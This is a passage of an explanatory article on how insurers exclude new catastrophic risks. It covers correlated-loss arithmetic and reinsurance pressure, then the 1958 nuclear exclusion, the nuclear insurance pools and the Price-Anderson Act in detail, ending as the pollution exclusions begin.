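# How insurers have excluded new catastrophic risks, from nuclear accidents to artificial intelligence

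## How liability insurance works and why insurers exclude some risks

An insurance policy is a contract in which the buyer pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay if an uncertain event causes a loss. An exclusion is a clause that removes a stated kind of loss from that promise. Most exclusions are routine. A shop's general liability policy, for example, leaves out car accidents because the shop buys separate auto insurance. But insurers have also used exclusions to stop covering new catastrophes that they had never priced. In the United States, they excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies in the late 1950s, pollution in stages between 1970 and 1986, and terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They have since fought over coverage for viruses and state-backed cyberattacks, and since 2025 some have moved to exclude harm caused by artificial intelligence.

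### Liability and property policies

Liability insurance pays for harm the policyholder is legally responsible for causing to others, while property insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses. If a warehouse fire spreads next door, the owner's property policy pays to rebuild the warehouse, and their liability policy pays the neighbor's claim. Many large firms buy "all-risks" property policies, which cover every cause of damage that the policy does not exclude. Property policies often include business-interruption cover, which replaces income lost while the business cannot operate. Small firms tend to buy these types of cover in one package, such as the one for shops and apartment buildings described in Insurance Services Office's *General ISO Businessowners Overview* (2025).

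The terrorism, pandemic and NotPetya cases wholly or partly concern property policies. After September 11, claims for damaged buildings mattered as much as lawsuits. Restaurants that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic claimed for their own lost income. NotPetya, a malware attack that spread worldwide in 2017, disabled the computers of companies that then claimed on their property policies. The pollution and AI cases mainly concern liability policies, and the nuclear case involves both.

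The main US business liability policy is the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, which insurers called "comprehensive" until 1986. Before the Second World War, a liability policy listed the dangers it covered. The CGL policy instead started from the premise that it covered all liability "unless specifically excluded", according to the local insurance regulator quoted by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals in *Richardson v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company* (2003). The policy therefore covers a new danger from the day it appears, even one the insurer never considered, until someone writes an exclusion.

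The insurer pays up to a limit, often $1 million per incident for a small business. Traditionally, it also pays the policyholder's legal defense costs on top of that limit. Most CGL policies are "occurrence" policies, which cover injuries that happen during the policy year, no matter when the victim sues. A "claims-made" policy instead covers only claims made during the policy year, so the insurer faces no new claims under it after the year ends.

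### Standard forms and state review

Insurers rarely write CGL policies from scratch. They use forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), now part of the data company Verisk. Eleven insurance rating bureaus merged to create ISO in 1971, according to the federal appeals court opinion *In re Insurance Antitrust Litigation* (1991). ISO also collects claims data on each form and uses the data to suggest prices. Insurers share forms mainly because few have enough claims of their own to estimate the cost of a risk, and they can pool their claims data only if their policies offer roughly the same coverage.

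ISO can put an exclusion in the main form, where it applies to every buyer, or publish it as an endorsement, a separate page that an insurer may choose to attach to a policy.

State regulators review policy wording, with varying strictness. *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, lists the states' rules. New York and California require insurers to get approval before using a policy form, though a form can take effect if the regulator has not acted within 30 days. Ohio lets insurers use a form once they have filed it. Washington lets them sell a commercial policy first and file the form within 30 days. South Dakota exempts commercial policies altogether. Several other states exempt policies sold to large commercial buyers, so the regulator may never see the exclusions in those policies.

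Regulators' review matters because policyholders seldom negotiate these terms. New Jersey's supreme court observed, in a passage that the District of Columbia Court of Appeals adopted, that if anyone with interests opposed to the insurers' had examined the pollution clause, it was the state regulators. Review can also be slow. When ISO introduced new CGL forms in 1986, many insurers held back from using them, partly because nobody fully understood what the forms would do, according to PropertyCasualty360's *History of the CGL Policy* (2017).

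### Ten thousand policies and one cause

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit, and each policyholder has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. On average, ten policyholders have such a loss each year, so the insurer's expected payout is $10 million a year, or $1,000 per policy. The expected payout is the same whether the losses are independent or all come from one cause.

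The spread around that average depends on whether the losses are independent. If they are, the standard deviation of the yearly bill is about $3.2 million. Fewer than one year in a thousand would bring more than 21 claims, so an insurer with $21 million on hand could almost always pay. If instead a single cause triggers every policy or none, the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other one. The expected bill is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is about $316 million.

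Real portfolios lie in between, and even a small correlation between policies makes the total much more variable. For n policies, each with standard deviation σ (here about $31,600) and an average correlation ρ between any two, the standard deviation of the total is σ√(n(1 + (n−1)ρ)). Raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 increases it from $3.2 million to about $32 million.

Suppose investors want 5% a year for keeping capital at risk to cover losses that exceed premiums. In the independent case, the insurer needs about $11 million of this capital, which adds about $55 to the price of each policy. In the common-cause case, it needs almost $10 billion, which adds about $50,000 to a policy whose expected loss is $1,000. Few customers would pay that. A regulator could also miss the problem by testing solvency against the worst year in 200, when the common-cause insurer would lose nothing.

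The economist Dwight Jaffee, in *Commentary* (2006), accepted the arithmetic behind this argument that correlated losses are hard to insure, but pointed out that an insurer's shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so in theory they should not demand much extra return for a rare disaster at one of them. Jaffee attributed much of insurers' reluctance to cover such losses to managers, who lose their jobs if they bankrupt the firm, and to regulators and customers who balk at the price. After Hurricane Katrina, Allstate's president had said that insurance was meant for "things that happen with great frequency and don't cost that much money", which Jaffee took as a sign of managers protecting themselves. Whatever the reason, capital is still expensive for the insurer that has to raise it. Jaffee was writing about natural disasters and terrorism, and it is less clear how far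 the argument applies to liability, where losses can take decades to emerge.

### Reinsurance and capacity

Few insurers could pay $10 billion alone, so insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which take a share of the risk, usually under yearly contracts called treaties. This protects the insurer from a catastrophe and lets it sell more policies than its own funds would allow. Capacity, the largest amount insurers are together willing to put at risk on one policyholder or event, therefore depends heavily on reinsurers.

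Reinsurance also gives reinsurers influence over policy wording. If the insurer above keeps $200,000 of each $1 million limit and passes on the rest, its own share of the common-cause disaster is $2 billion. If the next reinsurance treaty excludes that cause and the insurer continues to cover it, its share rises to $10 billion. The simplest way to avoid this is to copy the reinsurer's exclusion into its own policies, and its competitors have the same reason to do so at their own renewals.

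The best-documented example comes from *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), a U.S. Supreme Court antitrust case in which nineteen states accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to change the CGL policy. According to the complaints, two large insurers objected to new forms that ISO had approved for 1984, but the relevant committees outvoted them. One of the two, Hartford, then turned to General Re, the largest American reinsurer. The reinsurers' trade association told ISO that its members would not reinsure policies written on the new forms, and many London reinsurers sent similar messages. ISO then invited reinsurers to address its executive committee for the first time, and their position was "changes in the CGL forms or no reinsurance". ISO replaced the 1984 forms with the 1986 ones, which excluded pollution far more broadly. Once most of the states whose approval it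 needed had agreed, ISO stopped supplying data and prices for the 1973 form, which most of its members could then no longer afford to use.

The Supreme Court took these allegations as true only to decide whether the case could go ahead, and it let most of the claims proceed. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, records a $36 million settlement in 1995. The alleged agreement made the conduct an antitrust matter, but reinsurers who each decided separately to drop a risk would put much the same pressure on insurers.

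### Other reasons to exclude

Insurers also lack data on new risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that an insurer usually deals with this by selling small policies, waiting for claims and adjusting the price. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so has a stake in the subject.) This does not work for catastrophes, because the first claim may ruin the insurer, and Trout finds that insurers facing novel catastrophic risks typically leave the market. A lack of data does not always prevent coverage, though. Jaffee notes that insurers covered telecommunications satellites from the first launch.

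Insurers also worry about paying twice for one event. Suppose each of the 10,000 policyholders also buys a separate $1 million policy for a new risk, and the CGL policy does not mention that risk. One accident could then draw on the limits of both policies. If a common cause led to full-limit losses for every policyholder, insurers could owe $20 billion, although the premiums for only half of that cover accounted for the risk. If the CGL policy excludes the risk, only the separate policy covers the loss.

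The law can also change after the insurer has set the price. An occurrence policy sold in 1975 can produce a claim in 1995 that a court decides under liability rules written after the insurer calculated the premium. For example, workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later. Insurers also had to pay "many billions of dollars" for pollution between 1970 and 1985 under laws that did not exist when they wrote their pollution exclusion, according to the insurance regulator in *Richardson*.

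### Silent cover and the alternatives to exclusion

Silent cover is cover that exists only because a policy does not mention a risk. Affirmative cover names the risk and charges for it. The terms became common in the debate over cyberattacks, and Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, formally adopted them in *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017). The regulator told insurers to find and reduce their unintended exposure, for example by charging more and making the cover explicit, excluding the risk, or setting a specific limit on the cover. An insurer could also keep the cover at no extra charge if its board had confirmed that the company could bear the potential losses.

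In the example, a special limit of $100,000 for the common cause cuts the worst bill from $10 billion to $1 billion. Every policyholder keeps some protection but must pay the remaining 90% of a full loss. Raising the price keeps full cover in place, but at $50,000 a policy most buyers would leave. Selling affirmative cover separately limits the exposure to firms that choose to buy it. If 500 do, the insurer could owe $500 million. But the firms most at risk are the most eager to buy, which pushes the price up again. An exclusion cuts the bill to zero and doesn't require the insurer to estimate the probability, which is much of its appeal when the probability is unknown.

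### How courts read exclusions

Antoinette Richardson, a security guard at an apartment complex, sued the company that ran it, alleging that carbon monoxide from a leaking furnace had caused her brain damage. The company's insurer, Nationwide, asked a federal court to rule that it owed nothing, because the commercial general liability policy excluded injuries from "pollutants", which the policy defined to include fumes. The trial judge agreed. On appeal, the question went to the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, which ruled for Richardson.

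The court applied a general rule of American insurance law, known as *contra proferentem*, that judges read ambiguous wording against the insurer because the insurer wrote it. The insurer also has to prove that an exclusion applies, which means showing that its reading is the only fair one. Because insurers had introduced the clause to avoid paying to clean up industrial waste, the court thought a reasonable reader could conclude that it did not apply to a faulty furnace.

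One judge dissented, arguing that carbon monoxide is plainly a fume and that the ordinary policyholder knows nothing about the clause's history. Some other courts, including Florida's supreme court, refuse to look at the history when they find the words clear. So the rule helps policyholders only after a judge has found the clause ambiguous, and judges disagree about which clauses are.

A liability policy usually covers a risk it doesn't mention, and it may well cover one that it excludes in loose wording. Careful drafters therefore tend to write exclusions broader than the danger that prompted them.

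### The argument over exclusions

Insurers say exclusions keep them in the market. Joe Lam, a Verisk executive who helped write ISO's recent exclusions for generative AI, told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". On this view, a bakery that cannot buy a CGL policy is worse off than one whose policy excludes a remote catastrophe. Verisk sells the forms, but history offers some support for the argument. The US liability insurance market came close to collapse in the 1970s and 1980s, and Gron and Sykes (2002), in *A Role for Government?*, observe that past insurance crises all followed large losses that insurers had not anticipated.

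Policyholders answer that they never agreed to the trade. New Jersey's supreme court said the typical business "rarely sees the policy form until after the premium has been paid". When ISO changes a standard form, the old cover can disappear from most of the market at once. Exclusions also affect the people a business injures. If Nationwide had won, Richardson could have collected damages only from the management company's own assets. A company with few assets can cause far more harm than it can pay for, and an exclusion then leaves the injured person with the loss.

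Both arguments depend on whether policyholders can still buy the excluded cover. They lose little if another insurer sells it at a price they can afford. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that broad AI exclusions could make policies less attractive and that some insurers may prefer to cover the risk for an extra premium. Those insurers could cover only losses that their reinsurers will share or that they can afford to bear alone.

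## Nuclear accidents: the exclusion of 1958, the insurance pools and the Price-Anderson Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States, and reactor builders soon asked insurers for liability limits of $50 million to $100 million. Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), written from the insurers' side, describes a $5 million limit as "a big deal" at that time. Butler guessed that liability insurers in the United States and abroad could together have provided no more than $20 million for one policyholder.

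Nobody knew how much cover a reactor needed. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of civilian reactors, published estimates prepared largely by the Brookhaven National Laboratory. The estimates for a complete meltdown of a large reactor ranged from no injuries and $500,000 of property damage to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Some experts refused to put odds on such an accident, while others suggested between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. Even if every meltdown caused the full $7 billion of damage, those odds imply an average property loss of between $7 and $70,000 a year for each reactor. Claims could also arrive very late, since radiation can cause leukemia years after exposure and might harm the victims' children.

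### The pools

The AEC appointed a group of leading insurance executives to study the problem. They visited government nuclear sites and concluded that the only solution was to form insurance pools, in which many insurers jointly write one dangerous risk and each takes a fixed share. In the spring of 1956, insurers owned by shareholders set up the Nuclear Energy Liability Insurance Association (NELIA). Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, set up their own pool, which issued its liability policies under the name Mutual Atomic Energy Liability Underwriters (MAELU). By 1959 NELIA had 141 members and offered up to $46.5 million per site. The mutual pool had 105 members and offered $13.5 million, for a total of $60 million.

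NELIA recruited members by writing to every shareholder-owned insurer that a standard directory listed as selling miscellaneous liability cover, asking each to risk at least $25,000 per site. A member owed only its own percentage of a claim, even if another member failed to pay. Reinsurers, many of them abroad, supplied about 30% of the capacity. In *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, a 1968 sequel to Butler's paper, McClure remarked that a contamination loss in Iowa could cost an Australian insurer a little money.

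Members also had to give up insuring the most dangerous nuclear risks on their own. American insurers had tried optional pools before, but members had used them to unload the risks they did not want to keep, and the pools lost money. NELIA and the mutual pool therefore became the only way their members could insure a reactor.

### The Price-Anderson Act of 1957

Sixty million dollars was still less than 1% of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate. The insurers never opposed a government guarantee above what they could cover, and asked only that the government stay out of the first $60 million. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, and some writers now propose copying it for AI.

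The Act required a reactor operator to prove that it could pay claims up to a set amount, which the law called "financial protection". An operator could meet the requirement with its own funds, but by 1959 every operator had bought a pool policy. Above the required amount, the government promised to pay up to $500 million per accident. The Act capped everyone's combined liability at the sum of these two amounts, so the cap for an accident at a large reactor with $60 million of insurance was $560 million. If claims exceeded the cap, a court would divide the money among the victims.

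The government's promise protected anyone who might be liable for an accident, including the plant's designer, its suppliers and the owner of an airplane that crashed into the reactor. To match it, the pools wrote policies that insured everyone except the federal government. The same policy would pay no matter which company was to blame, so victims would not have to wait while the companies argued over fault.

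Congress required as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell for reactors that could generate at least 100,000 kilowatts of electricity, and let the AEC set lower amounts for smaller ones. The AEC published a temporary formula within eight days of the Act taking effect. A reactor generating 100,000 kilowatts of electricity produces about 400,000 kilowatts of heat, so the AEC divided $60 million by 400,000 and got $150 of cover per thermal kilowatt. A reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat therefore needed $15 million of cover. The AEC also set a minimum of $250,000.

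This upset the pools. Most private reactors then were research reactors producing less than 1,000 kilowatts of heat. The formula gives less than $150,000 for reactors of that size, so they needed only the $250,000 minimum. Butler complained that the pools had raised $60 million to serve customers who needed about as much insurance as many people carried on their cars. The pools might have shut down if they had not committed to Congress to insure the large reactors of the future, and if other nuclear firms had not wanted insurance. NELIA expected to collect little more than $500,000 in premiums in 1959. The AEC later raised the required amounts, and as larger reactors opened, the pools' combined premiums reached about $3 million a year by 1968.

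### Why the exclusion freed capacity

On March 1, 1958, insurers began attaching a nuclear exclusion to all business liability policies. On June 1, they began adding a shorter version to family car and personal liability policies. By then, the pools had been selling nuclear cover for about a year.

The exclusion's main purpose was to stop pool members paying more than once for the same accident. Suppose an insurer has pledged $500,000 to the pool for each reactor. It also sells ordinary $1 million liability policies to the architect who designed the plant, the company that made its valves and the trucking firm that hauls its fuel. If victims sue all three after an accident, the insurer could owe $3.5 million. An insurer facing that risk would pledge less to the pool, or nothing. If the ordinary policies exclude nuclear claims, the most it can lose is $500,000, and it can afford to pledge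 the whole amount.

Reinsurers faced the same problem on a larger scale, because each one reinsured many insurers. Pool members accepted matching exclusions in their reinsurance treaties, which left the reinsurers free to support the pools. Butler thought it almost certain that insurers outside the pools also used the exclusion, since a company that left it out would probably have had no reinsurance for a nuclear claim. As a result, the operator of one reactor could buy about three times as much liability cover as the whole market could offer a few years earlier.

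### The exclusion, part by part

Butler reprinted in full a revised version of the business endorsement that insurers were about to file with the states. Under its opening paragraph, the policy does not cover anyone who is also insured under a pool policy for the same injury. Because pool policies insured almost everyone who could be liable, the exclusion applied even to people who had never bought nuclear insurance. McClure gives the example of a driver, "Mr. B", who somehow becomes liable for a nuclear accident at a company's plant. The company's pool policy automatically insures Mr. B, so his car insurer owes nothing.

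The exclusion still applied after the pool policy had paid out its full limit. At a licensed reactor, the government's $500 million guarantee then took effect. But the AEC had not extended the guarantee to factories that made reactor fuel, some of which bought as little as $250,000 of pool cover. A supplier used to carrying $10 million or $20 million of liability insurance could find that its own policy excluded an accident at a fuel factory and that the factory's policy had already paid out in full. The pools created a separate policy for suppliers and transporters to fill this gap.

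The next paragraph deals with accidents for which a pool policy might not exist. It removes cover if the law required someone to provide financial protection, even if that person had chosen to use their own money instead of buying insurance. It also removes cover for any policyholder the government had promised to indemnify. The drafters were thinking of suppliers to government sites such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington, where the government was starting to provide its guarantee without private insurance to pay first.

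Another paragraph removes medical payments, a small benefit that liability policies pay to injured people whether or not the policyholder was at fault. First-aid payments had no dollar limit. After a major release of radiation, insurers might have owed medical payments on every business policy in the area.

The broadest denial applies whether or not anyone else has insured the risk. It covers harm from nuclear material at a facility that the policyholder owns or operates, and harm from spent fuel or nuclear waste that the policyholder has handled. For suppliers, it also excludes any nuclear claim involving a facility outside the United States and Canada, and claims for damage to the nuclear plant itself. The pools wanted to keep their liability money for the public, and plant owners could insure their own buildings through separate property pools.

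The endorsement is long because the drafters wanted some nuclear risks to stay in ordinary policies. They kept cover for uranium mining and refining up to enrichment, because natural uranium is not very hazardous. They also kept cover for the radioactive isotopes that hospitals, laboratories and factories use, such as the source inside a gauge that measures cigarettes. A laboratory that irradiated samples with cobalt stayed with its usual insurer, but one that used spent reactor fuel for the same job had to go to the pools, because a crack in the fuel's metal casing could be very dangerous. A workshop that processed enriched uranium counted as a nuclear facility only if it had more than 250 grams of uranium-235 on the premises, or more than 25 grams of plutonium or uranium-233, which are well below the amounts needed for a chain reaction.

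Suppliers also kept their ordinary cover when there was no substitute for it. If a faulty valve caused a release of radiation at a reactor with no pool policy, government guarantee or legally required self-insurance, the valve maker's usual policy would still pay for injuries and damage to neighbors' property, though not for damage to the reactor.

The endorsement takes its definitions of "source material", "special nuclear material" and "byproduct material" from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act's definitions were long and technical, and the AEC could change them by regulation. If the insurers had written their own, the exclusion would have stopped matching the law whenever the AEC changed a definition, and some material might have been covered by two insurers or by none.

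State regulators approved most of this. McClure reports that New York never approved the exclusion for car liability insurance, and Massachusetts never approved it for compulsory car insurance.

### Property policies

Insurers also excluded nuclear damage from property policies. McClure quotes the exclusion clauses but gives no date for them, and Butler's 1958 dates apply to liability policies.

Under the standard fire policy, "fire" did not include nuclear reaction, radiation or radioactive contamination, but the policy still covered a fire that a nuclear reaction started. If a reactor accident set a neighbor's barn alight, the fire insurer would pay for the burned barn but not for a contaminated house next to it. Boiler and machinery policies were stricter and excluded any loss that a nuclear accident caused. By 1968 all ordinary policies had some nuclear exclusion except the New York and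 Massachusetts car policies and those for aircraft liability, workers' compensation, personal accident, burglary, employee dishonesty, surety bonds and ocean shipping.

Plant owners could buy replacement cover from the property pools, which initially offered up to $60 million per site. Including liability cover, the pools could owe $120 million for one accident, a figure they had raised to $148 million by 1966. The property pools considered covering only nuclear damage and leaving fires and explosions to ordinary insurers. They sold all-risks policies instead because, after an explosion at a reactor, it might be impossible to tell whether the explosion had caused the nuclear damage or the other way round.

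These policies did not restore all the cover that the exclusions had removed. In 1968 the pools still refused to cover a power company's lost income while its reactor was shut down, and suppliers could not buy insurance against a power company's claim for that income. Homeowners could not buy nuclear cover for their own houses and had to rely on a claim against the reactor's operator.

### What the pools sold

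Butler wrote that underwriters handling $60 million limits felt "stark terror" about any chance that two limits could apply to one loss. An ordinary liability policy paid up to its limit for each accident, and courts had sometimes decided that what the insurer considered one accident was two or more. The pools' policies therefore had no expiry date and a single limit for their whole life. Legal costs also counted toward the limit, which was new. Insurers expected expensive arguments about whether radiation had caused an illness that people also get for other reasons.

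The policy for suppliers went further. All the supplier policies that applied to one accident could together pay no more than the pools' capacity minus the limit of the plant's own policy. If the plant had bought the full $60 million, the supplier policies would pay nothing. Any money that remained went to the earliest claims, so a supplier sued later might get nothing from a policy it had paid for. Butler admitted that this might look unfair, but saw no other way to keep the pools' promise to their members.

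Tying private policies to a federal law also had odd results. The government's guarantee covered the operator's own property away from the reactor site, so the pools had to cover it too. Power companies then began building second reactors next to their first ones. The AEC treated a new reactor as off-site until its fuel arrived, so the liability policy on the old reactor also insured the new one against nuclear damage. McClure called this "a bitter pill".

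### Pricing a risk with no losses

The pools had no past claims from which to calculate a price. Their committees looked at suspension bridges and ocean liners, which are worth a great deal and rarely destroyed, but drew no firm conclusion. They also looked at what banks charge for promising to lend money on demand, usually 0.25% to 0.5% a year. On $60 million, that would be $150,000 to $300,000 a year. The pools quoted prices from $30,500 to $364,000 a year for $60 million of cover.

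Underwriters scored each reactor on its design, use, power level and location, and on the strength of its containment building. The score determined the price of the first $1 million of cover. Each further million cost less because underwriters assumed that a large loss was less likely than a small one. The table shows the calculation for the most expensive reactor that the pools had quoted by 1959.

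| Layer of cover | Price per $1 million | Price of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| Next $4 million | $28,000 | $112,000 |
| Next $5 million | $11,200 | $56,000 |
| Next $10 million | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| Next $20 million | $2,800 | $56,000 |
| Last $20 million | $1,400 | $28,000 |
| Total: $60 million | | $364,000 |

Some people outside the industry thought these prices too high. The pools' best answer was their refund plan. They put about 70% of each premium into a reserve for claims and returned the unused part ten years later. They first devised the plan to solve a tax problem. The government would have taxed unspent premiums as profit, but agreed not to if the money could never go to the insurers. Policyholders paid $357,465 in premiums for 1958 and got back $241,209 in 1968. In their first eleven years, the pools recorded only $112,000 of liability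 losses, mostly from one fatal accident at a Rhode Island fuel plant and a disputed claim about a birth defect.

Insurers spent 5% of the premium on inspections, compared with 3.5% for ordinary liability insurance, because few engineers were qualified to do them. Under the property policy, if an inspector found a dangerous machine and the owner refused to take it out of service, the insurer could suspend cover immediately. The present-day pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), still inspects each site and can add a surcharge based on what its engineers find. Trout reports that ANI's ratings tend to agree with the findings of government inspectors and with a safety index that the industry keeps mostly private. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in safety, although agreement among inspectors is weaker evidence than a record of accidents would be.

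Cover has become cheaper relative to its size. The 1959 price in the table is about 0.6% of the limit. Sites with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover, or about 0.2%.

### Three Mile Island and the shift to the industry's own money

The pools raised their liability limit to $74 million in 1966, and Congress cut the government's layer to $486 million, which left the ceiling at $560 million. Congress also addressed the fear that insurers would delay claims by disputing fault. Some lawyers wanted to make reactor operators liable regardless of fault. Insurers objected, mainly because the idea might spread to other dangerous industries. As a compromise, the pools and operators agreed to waive the defense that the operator had not been negligent, but only for serious accidents, such as one that killed or hospitalized at least ten people.

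In December 1975 Congress changed who paid for the second layer. It replaced the government's guarantee for large reactors with "retrospective premiums", which reactor owners pay only after an accident that exceeds the private insurance. The owners of all the other reactors, rather than taxpayers, would help to pay for one owner's accident. The new system is described in a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over from the AEC as regulator.

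On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pools had $140 million of cover available for the site. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a summary from July 2025, says that money was already on hand when the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not spend, which some did. The pools also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families and later settled a class action for economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million, so the other reactor owners did not have to contribute.

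After the accident, the NRC worried that an owner might not be able to pay for cleaning up its own site, and began requiring property insurance for that purpose. The minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion per site. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is the only company that sells this insurance to reactor owners today.

Each site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance, up from $450 million before 2024. If an accident costs more, reactor owners must split the excess equally among all reactors in the system, up to about $158 million per reactor. The system has 95 reactors, including one closed reactor in California, so this layer can provide about $15 billion. If the money runs short, a court can order a further 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The total ceiling is a little over $16 billion, compared with about $700 million in 1987. The regulator adjusts the reactor owners'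 share for inflation every five years, according to the American Nuclear Society.

Owners pay most of this money only after an accident. The yearly installments cannot exceed $24.7 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). At that rate, collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. If the damage exceeds the ceiling, Congress has committed only to consider providing more.

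As the ceiling has grown, private insurers' share of it has fallen from about 11% in 1957 to about 3% today. Trout notes that ANI's limit has not grown substantially since 1957 after inflation, although the insurers now pass on less of the risk to reinsurers. More than 60 years of experience have made them confident about the risk they first took on, but they have left the rest to others.

### What the premiums implied about the odds

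Premiums also roughly reflect how likely insurers think an accident is. Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, used this idea in 1973 at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. Insurers then charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover above $40 million, and about 58% of the premium was available to pay claims. If $580 a year was enough to cover a possible loss of $1 million, the insurers were assuming that the chance of such a loss was no more than about 1 in 1,700 a year.

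The government was more optimistic. Its Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. In *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, the economist William Wood calculated that, under the government's figures, an accident that did as much damage to the public as Three Mile Island should have happened about once in 33,000 reactor-years. It had happened after about 500, and under those figures the chance of seeing one so early was about 1.5%. The premiums implied a chance of roughly 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year for an accident of that size, which was still too low but much closer to the actual record.

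Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) found a larger gap in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study of how to pay for closing down old reactors. According to Trout, the premiums implied a serious accident once every 400 reactor-years, 50 times the rate the government had estimated. A 1992 study of accident data found the insurers' figure more accurate. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe well in advance.

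That is probably too generous. Chernick and colleagues used premiums from 1981, two years after the accident, when insurers had good reason to raise their estimates. Denenberg's figure does come from before Three Mile Island, but it depends on the $1,000 price, which was a minimum. The pools' general manager had said that no company would tie up its money for less. McClure wrote in 1968 that insurers needed a meaningful return on a large limit even if the danger was close to zero, and that the pools still did not know whether their premiums were about right. The premiums may show only that insurers who risk their own money are more cautious than engineers who add up the ways a machine could fail. In this case the insurers' estimate was better, partly because the engineers could not be sure that they had thought of all those ways.

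### The argument over the cap

Critics say the cap on liability subsidizes nuclear power, and the insurers who helped design the system did not really deny it. Butler wrote in 1959 that "some sort of government subsidy or protection is implicit" if the industry was to grow. McClure called the government's guarantee a subsidy in effect, because the government charged so little for it.

Wood objected on grounds of safety as well as money. In his view, Congress had assumed that accidents were very unlikely and that operators would be just as careful whether or not they had to pay for the damage. He thought that Three Mile Island had undermined the first assumption and that there was reason to doubt the second. Inflation had also steadily reduced the real value of the $560 million ceiling, while reactors got bigger and more people lived near them. *Who Should Pay for Nuclear Accidents?*, an article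 in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, added that the Act completely shielded the manufacturers of reactor equipment, even though faulty parts had contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

The anti-nuclear group NIRS tells people to look for the nuclear exclusion in their home insurance and treats it as proof that insurers found nuclear power too dangerous to insure fully. The NRC says ordinary policies leave out nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson already covers them. Butler's account supports both explanations, since insurers wrote the exclusion to avoid paying twice but also said plainly that they could not cope with the worst case. For homeowners, the exclusion matters only after a very large accident, because the reactor owners' money replaces the missing cover up to about $16 billion. Above that, homeowners have no insurance and no right to sue for the rest.

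Supporters reply that without the Act there would be no industry to insure. When Congress debated its renewal in 1975, Senator John Pastore said that losing it would be "the end of the nuclear industry in this country". Supporters also say that victims can collect quickly from a large fund instead of suing a company that might go bankrupt. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, quotes the Department of Energy's earlier findings that the system reduces drawn-out litigation and has "no satisfactory alternatives". Those findings concern the government's guarantee for its own contractors, who benefit from it directly, so the findings are weaker evidence about commercial reactors.

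Pastore's argument does not really answer the charge of subsidy, since an industry that would close without a legal protection depends on it. The benefit to victims is a better answer, and it has become stronger since 1975 because reactor owners now guarantee about $15 billion that taxpayers or victims might otherwise have had to pay. The remaining subsidy is the damage above the ceiling, which an operator without the cap would have to pay until it ran out of assets.

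The objection that sharing the bill weakens operators' incentive to prevent accidents is harder to dismiss. After a large accident, the operator at fault pays the same $158 million per reactor as an operator across the country that did nothing wrong. It would also lose its own plant, which might be reason enough to be careful. But for an accident costing $2 billion, it would owe the public almost the same amount as its competitors. The shared bill does give every owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

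Congress has never settled the argument, but it has kept renewing the Act. In 2005 it extended the Act to 2025, and in 2024 to the end of 2065.

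## Pollution: from the 1970 exclusion to the absolute exclusion of 1986

Insurers excluded nuclear accidents before any reactor had harmed the public, but they did not exclude pollution from CGL policies until 1970. By then, factories had been dumping waste for decades, and policies already sold covered much of the damage. The 1970 exclusion also contained an exception that courts interpreted in opposite ways. Insurers dropped the exception in 1986, and courts then disagreed about how far the new exclusion reached.

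### From "accident" to "occurrence"

A chemical plant's underground solvent tank might burst one night and flood the neighbor's land, or it might leak for ten years before anyone notices a smell in the neighbor's well. Most disputes over pollution cover have been about slow leaks.

Before 1966, the CGL policy covered damage "caused by accident" without defining "accident." Courts generally asked whether the policyholder had expected the harm and gave less weight to how quickly it happened, as the New Jersey Supreme Court recounted in *Morton Intern., Inc. v. General Acc. Ins. Co. of America* (1993). The policy could therefore cover gradual pollution as well as a sudden event such as a burst tank. In 1955, for example, Alabama's supreme court treated a gradual leak of gasoline into a well as an accident.

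In 1966 insurers replaced "accident" with "occurrence", which they defined to include "injurious exposure to conditions", provided that the policyholder neither expected nor intended the damage. The policy now clearly covered slow leaks. It also covered some deliberate dumping, since a plant that poured waste into a pit on purpose could still claim if it had not expected the waste to reach the neighbor's well. According to a law review article that the New Jersey court quoted, insurers "aggressively marketed" their cover for gradual pollution.

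### The 1970 exclusion

Two oil spills changed insurers' minds about covering pollution. The tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off England in 1967, and an offshore well blew out near Santa Barbara, California, in 1969. The Insurance Rating Board, a predecessor of ISO, asked its drafting committee to consider an exclusion and reminded it that the current policy's drafters had meant to cover pollution injuries "to some extent".

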